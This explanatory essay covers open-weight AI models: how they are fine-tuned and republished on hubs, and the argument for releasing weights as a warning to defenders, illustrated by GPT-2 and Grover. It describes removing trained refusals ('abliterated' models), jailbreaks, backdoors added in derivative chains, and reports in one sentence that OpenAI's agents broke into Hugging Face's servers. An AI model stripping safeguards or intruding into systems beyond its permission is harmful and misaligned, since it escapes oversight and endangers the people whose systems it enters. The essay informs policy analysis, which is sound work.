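# Releasing AI model weights as a warning to defenders, and the fine-tuned copies that follow

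## Open-weight models, model hubs and who the defenders are

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download and run on their own machines. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published open-weight models, and people often alter these models and publish the altered copies. Some models have abilities that could do serious damage if misused, such as finding security holes in software. People in AI policy disagree about whether publishing the weights of such a model protects the public or endangers it.

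### Weights, and what it means to open them

A language model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples in its training data. The developer then saves the final weights as a set of files. These files and a fairly short program that does the arithmetic are enough to run the model.

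Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped prepare. Copying the finished files costs almost nothing, so a release gives downloaders the result of that training without the expense. They still need computers to run the model, and the largest models need servers that few individuals own, though downloaders can rent them.

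The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and customers can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a company it has licensed. Bengio and colleagues place models on a scale by how closed they are. At one end is Google's Flamingo, which outsiders cannot use at all. People can use the image generator Midjourney v7 through its own application, and programmers can build Claude 4 into other software through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own data. GPT-5 is still a closed model, because the fine-tuning happens on OpenAI's terms and customers never receive the weights. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. The makers of a few models, such as BLOOM, have also published the training data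 and code.

People often call all downloadable models "open source", but most of them are not. Source code is the text that programmers write, and open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone study, change and redistribute it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, says in an explainer on open models that software must meet ten criteria to count as open source, and that the licences of many published models do not meet them. Meta's Llama models are the usual example, because Meta restricts what users may do with them and publishes the code for running them but not the code for training them. Specialists still disagree about which parts of a model its developer must publish before the term applies, and CBS News, which takes "open source" to mean that the source code is public, describes Moonshot's Kimi as both open-weight and open source.

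Flaws are harder to trace in an open-weight model than in open-source software. A programmer who suspects a fault in open-source software can read the code and find the line responsible, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders who lack the training data will also often struggle to explain why a model gives a particular answer. They study an open-weight model mostly by running, testing and altering it. More people can do this than with a closed model, so someone is more likely to find a flaw, but Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed.

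### Which safeguards survive a download

Safeguards are measures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Developers put them in two places, and downloading a model affects the two very differently.

Some safeguards are in the weights. After the main training run, developers train the model further on human judgments of its answers, so that it learns to refuse a request for, say, a bomb recipe. They also collect jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) and train the model to resist them. A more drastic method is to remove dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, from the training data before the main training run, so that the model never learns it.

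Other safeguards operate outside the model. A filter checks each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring software looks for suspicious patterns of use, and staff can close accounts. After Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News observes that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude is a closed model that runs under the company's oversight.

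The model files don't include any of the surrounding safeguards. The filters are separate programs on the developer's servers, and when a model runs on someone else's machine, the developer has no log to inspect and no account to ban. A business that builds a product on an open-weight model can add its own filters, and a careful one will, but nothing requires it to.

An unmodified open-weight model from a major developer will still refuse many harmful requests, but those refusals are trained into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That is too strong for ordinary users, who will run into the refusals and probably give up. It is closer to the truth for people who will put in some effort or download a copy that someone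 else has already altered. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", a label for models whose refusals someone has removed.

Leaving harmful material out of the training data withstands fine-tuning better than teaching the model to refuse, because there is no refusal to remove and an adversary has to supply the missing knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this method prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, the model can lose some useful abilities as a result.

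Closed models are vulnerable to attack too. In one project, volunteers submitted over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each of which made a model break its developer's rules. If the developer of a closed model notices an attack, it can correct the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

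### What a model hub does

A model hub is a public site where people store, describe, download and republish models. The best known is Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive says that more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and that more than 200,000 companies find or run models through it (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). GitHub, which mainly hosts software, also carries some models.

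Each model on a hub has its own repository, a folder of files that keeps a record of earlier versions. It holds the weights, the settings a program needs to load them, and usually a model card, which describes the model's purpose, training data, test results and any safety features. The uploader writes the card, so it is only as reliable as the uploader. The model's page also names a licence, which sets out whether others may sell, alter or pass on the model. The licence can deter a company that worries about lawsuits and its reputation, but it will do little to stop a criminal because it doesn't technically prevent misuse.

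Visitors also see a download count, which roughly indicates interest but doesn't reliably measure use. It counts requests for the files, so one company's automated tests may add many downloads of the same model, while copies shared on a disk aren't counted.

CSET notes that an observer can use model hubs such as Hugging Face or GitHub to see who publishes models and when new fine-tuned versions appear. These versions are derivatives, which are models made by changing an existing model's weights, and their makers often test them less rigorously than the original developer tested the original. The hubs don't show who is fine-tuning models privately.

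A hub can also take a model down, and its terms of service may forbid models modified for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues regard removal as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But neither the hub nor the developer can recall copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

Whoever owns the hub decides how to use that power, and Hugging Face may soon have a new owner. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia has held a minority stake since 2023, according to Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l'IA ?*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027 but still needed regulatory clearance. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging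 Face, sources say* cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI.

Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every developer's models and will not require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also has a stake in the argument about open weights. It has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and shortly before the deal Huang co-wrote an open letter supporting open weights.

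### Defenders and adversaries

Who the "defenders" and "adversaries" are depends on the kind of harm, though debates about releasing models tend to treat them as two fixed groups. Cyber security is the clearest case.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to make a system do what its owner does not want. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 50-letter name but never check the name's length, so a longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability, such as entering an overlong name whose extra letters are commands that the computer then carries out. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, in this case by checking the length first. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix.

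A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Publishing it also shows attentive readers where the flaw was, so the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, is dangerous.

The defenders are the programmers who maintain software and write its patches, the security staff of companies, hospitals and public bodies who install those patches, and the researchers who look for flaws in order to report them. The adversaries include criminals, such as gangs that lock a victim's files and demand a ransom, and groups that work for governments. Both sides start by searching for vulnerabilities. Google built an AI agent called Big Sleep to help security researchers find unknown flaws, and in 2025 it reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one. Attackers could have used a similar tool to find the same flaw. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into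 their own systems, also write exploits. Their work is legitimate because the system's owner has permitted it, but a prompt gives no reliable evidence of permission.

In biology, the adversary is a person or state that wants to make or release a dangerous microbe or toxin. The defenders are more scattered. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the requested sequences and check who their customers are. Public health agencies watch for outbreaks, trace contacts and impose quarantines. Other defenders develop vaccines and antibiotics, which governments stockpile.

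Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text that people generate with AI. The adversaries are fraudsters, blackmailers, propagandists and people who make sexual images of others without their consent. The defenders include online platforms that try to detect and label such material, teachers who train people to recognise it, and organisations that warn customers or the press once a fake is circulating. Legislators are also defenders, since they can make people liable for producing or spreading such material.

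These defenders are not equally ready. Bengio and colleagues describe procedures for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature, but detection of AI-generated content as still in its infancy. They found little concrete evidence of how well most protective measures work against harms involving AI.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that governments should not prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. The two sides disagree about whether publishing the weights of a model with a dangerous ability gives defenders the means to prepare in time, or gives adversaries copies that nobody can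 take back.

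## How a released model is fine-tuned and republished

Most people who alter a released model want it to do some ordinary job better. The steps are much the same whoever takes them, so a harmless example shows how much work it takes to make a modified copy and how little the original developer is involved.

### One derivative from start to finish

Open Food Facts, a volunteer-run database of packaged foods, has a model on Hugging Face called spellcheck-mistral-7b. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a paper on identifying which models descend from which, lists it among the fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Contributors photograph food packets, and the software that reads the ingredients from the photographs can misread "wheat flour" as "wh3at flcur". A language model can correct such errors if it has learned how ingredient lists are normally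 written.

The team first chooses a base model, the existing model it will fine-tune. The model must be small enough to process many lists cheaply and must already handle the languages on the packets. Its licence must also let the team alter and republish it, as Mistral 7B's does.

Collecting the data usually takes longer than the training. The team gathers perhaps a few thousand faulty lists and pairs each with a corrected version. People can write the corrections, or a larger model can draft them for people to check. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error. If half the examples expand "veg. oil" to "vegetable oil" and half leave it unchanged, the model will do both, unpredictably. The team keeps a few hundred pairs out of the training set for testing.

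Training a model of this size on that much data takes hours on one rented graphics processor. The team then runs the new model on the lists it kept back and counts both the mistakes the model fixes and the correct words it spoils. It should also try the original model with a carefully written prompt, since tuning is unnecessary if the prompt does as well. A careful team also checks for side effects, because a model can lose old abilities while it learns a new one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even well-meant tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

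If the results are good, the team may compress the model to run on cheaper machines. It then uploads the files to a hub with a model card and fills in a field naming the base model, which lets the hub list the new model as derived from Mistral 7B.

Other people can now download the derivative and use it as a base model, perhaps compressing it for laptops or tuning it further on cosmetics labels. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees, each with a base model at its root. Open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification, sometimes in several countries. Casper and colleagues warn that anyone along the way can add a harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger). Having many stages also makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. If Mistral AI fixed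 a fault in the original model, every descendant would keep the fault until its own maker rebuilt it.

### What happens during training

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer gives the model inputs together with the outputs it should produce. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the desired output more probable, by reducing the sum of −log p over those tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. If the correct token is "wheat" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1.

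Preference training suits tasks where people can recognise a better answer more easily than write an ideal one. The trainer collects pairs of answers to the same request and marks the better one in each pair. In the older method, a second model learns to predict these choices, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. A newer and simpler method, direct preference optimization, doesn't need the second model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as a reference to keep the new model from drifting too far. A trainer could use it to teach the spelling corrector to leave odd but genuine brand names alone.

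Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts but no example answers. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and a test program finds that two of them work. Each success scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes the two successes more probable because they are 0.75 above the average, and the six failures less probable because they are 0.25 below it. GRPO also rescales these differences. The model can therefore find methods that nobody showed it. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, programming and breaking into a test computer.

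### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory than running the model. The training program must store each weight, the direction to change it, and a record of recent changes. In a common set-up, this takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights would need about 128 gigabytes, more than any ordinary graphics card has.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this cost. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it:

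W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W' is the matrix the tuned model uses, and B and A are two much smaller matrices that training fills in. The rank, r, sets how small they are, and α is a constant that scales the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, as some matrices in Mistral 7B do, and r is 16, then B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, so the two can be added. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

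W holds 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million. B and A together hold 2 × 16 × 4,096, or 131,072, so the trainer adjusts only 0.78% as many numbers as W holds. Doing this for all the main matrices in Mistral 7B means training about 42 million numbers, in a model that has more than 7 billion.

The drawback is that each of the correction matrix's 4,096 columns must be a mixture of the same 16 columns of B. This restriction seems to do little harm on a narrow task, presumably because the task requires a fairly simple change. Training all the weights usually works better when a model must learn a lot of new material.

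People call the pair B and A an adapter. Its 42 million numbers take up about 84 MB, while the full model takes more than 14 GB. The team can publish the adapter alone, for others to attach to their own copies of Mistral 7B, or add it into the weights and publish a complete model. A company can also keep one base model on its server and swap adapters for different jobs.

### Merging

Two derivatives of the same base can be combined without any training. If W is a matrix in the base model and W₁ and W₂ are the same matrix in two derivatives, one common recipe is:

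W(merged) = W + a(W₁ − W) + b(W₂ − W)

Each expression in brackets is what training changed in one derivative, and the person merging them chooses the numbers a and b to set the strength of each change. Someone could add the spelling corrector's changes to a version of Mistral 7B trained on Tatar, hoping to get a model that corrects Tatar ingredient lists. The arithmetic needs no training data and runs on an ordinary computer.

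Merging doesn't always work. If training raised a weight in one derivative and lowered it in the other, the changes partly cancel, and the merged model may do both jobs badly. Models with differently shaped matrices cannot be merged this way. But each attempt takes very little computing, so people can try many combinations and publish whichever scores best.

### Quantization, and who can run which model

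Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers, which can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. The compression program divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a step size for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest step. If the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.23 is stored as the whole number 2, and the computer reads it back as 0.2. The errors are small and partly cancel out over billions of weights, so a 4-bit model usually performs only a little worse than the original.

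Eight bits make one byte, so 8 billion weights take up 16 GB of memory at 16 bits each and 4 GB at 4 bits each.

| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 320 billion | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek R1) | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| 2.78 trillion | 5,560 GB | 2,780 GB | 1,390 GB |

Real files are slightly larger because they also hold the step sizes, and running a model takes extra memory for the text it is processing. Even so, an ordinary laptop can run an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits. A 320-billion-weight model at 4 bits needs several data-centre processors or an expensive workstation, which a company can afford but most individuals can't. The last row is the size of the largest open-weight model that a Chinese laboratory released in the first seven months of 2026, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*,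 an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A model of that size needs a large server at any of these precisions, though an organised group with money can rent such a server.

Many large models use only part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. This makes it much faster to run, but all the weights must still be in memory because the next token may use different ones.

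Some models are compressed to far fewer than 4 bits per weight. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) describes Bonsai, a 27-billion-weight model from Prism ML that stores each weight in 1.125 bits, so the weights fit in under 4 GB. It reportedly keeps about 90% of the original's ability, but that figure is an average, and the loss may be larger on long or difficult tasks, which matter most for dangerous abilities.

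Quantization also reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning. A trainer can store the original weights at 4 bits each and train a LoRA adapter on top of them at higher precision. An 8-billion-weight model then fits on a good gaming card during training as well as in use.

Most downloads are of small models. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the hub's August 2026 report. These totals include many small programs that sort or search text rather than write it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) left such programs out and followed about 1,500 prominent language models, among which those with fewer than 10 billion weights took about three quarters of downloads. Download counts understate the reach of the largest models, since a company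 can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

### How many derivatives there are

According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), Hugging Face took over 1,000 days from March 2022 to reach its first million models and only 335 more to reach its second. The hub held 2.96 million public models by the end of July 2026. In September, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn survey.

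Most of these models get little use. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of all downloads. The August report found that 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of downloads. The share of models with fewer than 200 downloads rose from about half in the March report to 85.6% in the August report. The hub added only about half a million models in the first seven months of the year, too few to explain the increase, so Hugging Face probably changed how it counts.

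People build on Alibaba's Qwen more than on any other model family. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. In its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, it counted 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Meta's total was well under half of Qwen's. New Qwen derivatives appeared at 180 to 210 a day, and by the end of November there were more than 170,000, about as many as expected at that rate.

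Alibaba claims more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that this is roughly double Hugging Face's figure. Alibaba may be including models on other sites, such as its own hub, ModelScope. The count also depends on what qualifies as a derived model. In March, Hugging Face already counted over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

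Qwen's share of derivatives depends even more on what one counts. The August figure for Qwen is about 5% of all models on the hub. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024, but they counted only derivatives of the language models they follow, required more than five downloads, and left out copies that were only compressed for home computers. The 69% is the better guide to which language model people choose to tune, because the 5% mostly reflects the number of other models on the hub.

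*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counts quantized and merged models as derivatives along with fine-tuned ones, but not models that copy only another model's design. All of these counts rely on uploaders to name a model's parent, and someone who wants to hide where a model came from can leave the field blank, which lowers the counts. Spam raises them, and Lambert and Brand blame it for most of an odd jump in June 2024.

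Individuals and small groups do much of the republishing. Independent developers' models rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and Hugging Face says these developers mainly compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions, is the hub's third-largest source of derivatives. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which cites the August report, Qwen's own team published only 54 of the 28,531 Qwen conversions in GGUF, a file format popular for running models at home. The AI Wire is a weaker source, but its other figures from that report match those published elsewhere. If this figure is also right, a person who runs Qwen on a laptop is probably using a file published by someone outside Alibaba.

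Large companies also build on other people's models. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the first seven months of 2026, most open-weight models with over 100 billion weights released by American organisations were tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models.

### What people use the weights for

Much fine-tuning adapts a model to a language or profession its developer neglected. Besides the spelling corrector, the Mistral 7B derivatives in *Witness Overlap* appear from their names to include models for Romanian, Tatar, Chinese conversation, mathematics and Brazilian clinical notes. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that researchers in Lausanne worked with the Red Cross on an open medical model and tuned it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines. The researchers are preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania.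 A hospital may also prefer such a model because patients' records need not leave the building.

Defenders also fine-tune released models. The networking and security company Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on text about computer security. A security team can use it to summarise alerts or identify the type of weakness behind a reported vulnerability, and can run it inside its own network, where attackers and suppliers won't see the details. Cisco has also published Antares for defensive security work. Derivatives like these are the most direct support for the idea that released weights help defenders, because Cisco could build Foundation-Sec only after Meta had published Llama.

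Researchers use weights in ways that a closed model's service rarely permits. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a CSET study, looked at about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight open-weight model families. In 258 cases, the work needed the weights. The study then compared what researchers had done with open models to what they had done in 137 papers that used closed models.

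They sorted the work into eight kinds. Anyone can prompt a model, open or closed, and record its answers, and the researchers with closed models did almost nothing else. Five kinds were possible only with the weights:

- training a model further on a large body of text to widen its knowledge
- compressing a model
- combining models
- modifying a model's structure
- measuring how well a model runs on particular hardware

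Some closed services allow limited fine-tuning and study of a model's internal workings, but most researchers who did either needed the weights.

The CSET sample is limited because its newest model family, Llama 3, dates from April 2024, and because sampling for the larger families started from the hundred most cited papers. The study therefore shows what researchers can do with weights better than how often they do it. A newer Hugging Face survey, reported by 凤凰网科技, covers the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. It found that papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one. Hugging Face has an interest in that result, though it fits with the CSET findings.

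Researchers may not need public weights. Miller and colleagues observe that developers of closed models could, in theory, offer much more control through their services. They think developers don't do so because they worry about intellectual property, competition and revenue.

### When tuning adds an ability

There is no mathematical reason to expect that fine-tuning can change a model's style, such as how polite it is, but cannot make it more capable, although people sometimes describe it that way. Training changes the same weights whether the examples teach a tone of voice or a programming language, and nothing in the model separates its style from its skills.

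One way tuning can add ability is by supplying knowledge the model lacked, as Cisco did with its security texts. Cisco reported that, in its own evaluations, Foundation-Sec-8B matched Llama 3.1 70B, a general model nearly nine times its size, on some security tests. One test involved matching known vulnerabilities to types of weakness, which falls well short of finding a new vulnerability. Still, tuning gave a small model an ability that would otherwise have required a much larger one.

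Fine-tuning can also make an ability reliable. A model may be able to do each part of a task but combine them correctly only 5% of the time, and fine-tuning on complete examples can raise that rate a great deal. For someone who wants finished work, a rise from 5% to 80% is practically equivalent to a new ability. Tests of the released model may therefore underestimate what its derivatives will be able to do.

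Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples cannot make a model broadly competent. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the main training run, from trillions of tokens of text. A few thousand examples can teach a model the form of an expert's answer without the understanding behind it, and it will then make confident mistakes when a question departs from the examples. Hugging Face says that tuning for a specific task often narrows the gap between small models and the best ones quickly. That is plausible for a single task, but a long project in which each step raises a different problem requires much broader knowledge.

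Reinforcement learning has a more definite limit, because it can only strengthen what the model sometimes gets right. If the model that makes eight attempts at each problem succeeds once in four tries, nearly every group of eight contains a success to learn from. If it succeeds once in a thousand, fewer than one group in a hundred does. In the rest, every attempt scores 0, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing. A trainer can begin with easier problems or give partial credit, but both take skill and computing time. A stronger base model succeeds more often from the start, so the same training achieves more.

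The data and training programs can be reused when a better base model comes out. The food database's team can train the new model on the corrections it already has, and may have a better spelling corrector within days. A security team can do the same with its old alerts, and a criminal group with the data it has collected.

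## The early-warning argument, premise by premise

Publishing a model's weights gives defenders and adversaries the same files on the same day, and both can fine-tune them. People who favour release on security grounds think defenders gain more from this than adversaries do. They usually make the case in a sentence or two: attackers will have the ability soon, so defenders had better see it first. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

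1. Adversaries will soon have the ability anyway, whatever this developer does.
2. Public release gives defenders knowledge or tools they would otherwise lack.
3. Defenders turn that knowledge or those tools into protection before attackers turn them into harm.
4. The misuse that the copies add is smaller than the harm that the warning prevents.

The argument depends on the fourth premise, and the other three are mostly reasons to believe it. If adversaries would otherwise have waited years, the fine-tuned copies add a lot of misuse. If defenders could have learned the same thing without the weights, the release itself prevents very little. If attackers work faster than defenders, much of the harm happens before the protection is ready. These conditions vary with the ability, so someone can consistently accept the argument for one model and reject it for the next.

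### What counts as a warning

People who make the argument have at least three different things in mind, and each needs a different kind of release.

Supporters of the argument sometimes mean that a release shows defenders what a model can do. A hospital manager who has put off replacing an old server may do it after reading that a model can break into a similar one in an afternoon. A demonstration, a test result or a private briefing could have the same effect, so this version of the argument gives little reason to publish weights. This kind of warning also achieves nothing when everyone already knows about the threat.

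Others mean that defenders can use the model. A programmer runs it on her own code and fixes the flaws it finds before anyone else looks for them. She needs access to the model for this, but people on both sides often skip the question of whether she needs the weights or only an account with the developer.

The remaining version is about society as a whole. On this view, closed models can become much more capable before outsiders understand what they can do, because the developer's safeguards and its customers' ordinary habits keep the worst uses out of sight. When developers steadily publish weights, criminals try those uses as soon as they can. The public and lawmakers learn from the resulting incidents what models can do while the damage is still limited, which prevents a much larger disaster later.

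Only this last version requires public weights, and it also requires misuse, since the misuse is the warning. For it to work, the early incidents must be small, people must notice them and trace them to AI, and governments must respond before the next model arrives. Open-weight models must also stay close behind closed ones and improve in modest steps, because the first incident after a big jump could be a large one. Closed models can supply warnings too. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, which alarmed people without anyone publishing weights.

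### The precedent in computer security

Security researchers had this argument long before AI developers did. A researcher who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell. Supporters of full disclosure publish every detail at once. They argue that criminals may already know about the flaw, that users cannot protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and that a company that ignored a private report will act once its customers are angry. Opponents reply that criminals read the same announcement and can attack while the company is still writing the patch. Many researchers follow a compromise known as responsible disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker first, give it time to prepare a patch, and then publish.

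Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined how AI researchers borrowed these ideas and whether doing so was justified. They cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publicity helps the defenders of open-source software because its flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who hear of a flaw will improve the code. Outsiders would not give this kind of help to an army that published a map of its minefields.

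They also describe a 2003 disclosure by Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, who published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that there was no simple, fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Publishing was normal in his field, but locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The locksmiths had a point that a programmer might miss, since a software update can't fix a mechanical lock.

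### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

OpenAI applied the idea to AI on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI called this decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

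Critics used the same analogy against it. The next day *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for releasing the model, without taking a position on whether OpenAI should have done so. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI was blocking independent researchers from studying the risks and looking for remedies, while powerful organisations could rebuild the model anyway. That objection contains the first two premises of the early-warning argument almost word for word.

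*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then published four versions of GPT-2 in order of size, from 124 million weights in February to the full 1.5 billion nine months later. Meanwhile, it gave four academic partners access to the larger versions under legal agreements or through a controlled interface. A team at Cornell University found that readers rated hand-picked fake stories from the two largest versions about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from different extremist ideologies and got text consistent with each. An existing detector missed text from these fine-tuned copies much more often than it missed ordinary machine text.

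The model was fairly easy to rebuild. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version before OpenAI had finished its releases, partly to prove that they could. A student in Munich planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no malicious code or large-scale misuse. Those people showed little understanding of the technology. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, and it had died down by May. A public warning can therefore attract some of the people it warns about, even when the developer withholds the weights. OpenAI conceded that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, so the episode is mainly evidence about low-skilled adversaries and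 a weak model.

OpenAI also meant the delay to give the public time to become more suspicious of what it read. It is hard to know whether that happened. When OpenAI released the full model, it gave a different defensive reason, saying that publishing the weights would help people detect GPT-2's writing.

Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, when he later defended publishing his own team's model in full, he said that these models did carry dangers and that this was a reason for openness. If harmlessness and danger both count in favour of release, no finding about a model could count against releasing it. The four premises at least make it possible to identify evidence against release.

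### The fake-news generator that detected itself

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) made the most careful early case for the "defenders use the model" version, and it included an experiment with Grover, a language model built to write fake news. A user supplied some of a headline, date, author and website, and Grover wrote a matching article. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, the average trustworthiness rating from human readers rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

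The team then trained Grover as a detector, using 5,000 articles it had written and 5,000 written by people, and tested it on new ones. The largest Grover detector was 92% accurate on articles by a Grover of the same size. The best detectors built on other models reached 73% by the team's headline figure and about 70% in their detailed results. The Grover detector also recognised articles by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, so releasing one generator could help defenders detect text from others. Zellers and colleagues concluded that release was critical, because defenders would have little recourse if developers kept generators private.

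The results support that conclusion less firmly than they seem to. The largest Grover had 1.5 billion weights, while no rival detector had more than 355 million. A Grover with 355 million weights scored 79.5%, so more than half of the largest model's lead over the best rival came from size. In another test, the team assumed that defenders had a weaker Grover and only 16 to 256 articles by the strongest one. Detection still reached about 78%, compared with roughly 50%, or chance, when defenders had only the articles. So defenders could get a fair part of the benefit from a smaller model and some samples.

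OpenAI's own work weakened the conclusion further. Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector based on RoBERTa, a model that cannot readily generate text, and it identified the full GPT-2's output about 95% of the time. They noted that this partly contradicted the Grover result. Such a detector needs samples of a generator's output, which a developer can publish without releasing the weights. OpenAI had done this in May 2019, when it released samples from all four sizes of GPT-2.

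Samples don't solve the problem of fine-tuned copies, however. After the OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simple detector that relied on the original model fell from 83–85% to 76%. Defenders who have the weights can make fine-tuned copies themselves and train their detectors on the output. That is a better reason to give defenders the weights than the one Zellers and colleagues emphasised. Adversaries can also use a published detector, by generating many articles and posting only the ones it misses.

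In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers gave two further reasons for release: Grover was not good enough to do serious damage, and anyone with $35,000 could train the largest version. The second point supports the claim that adversaries would have the ability anyway, but it undermines the claim that defenders would otherwise lack it. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the defenders against fake news are often companies like Facebook, which employ many AI researchers. Facebook could also pay the $35,000. The argument works only if adversaries can afford the ability without help, while the defenders who matter find it too expensive or too difficult to get. That can happen when the adversary is a government and the defender is a small hospital, but someone has to show it for each case.

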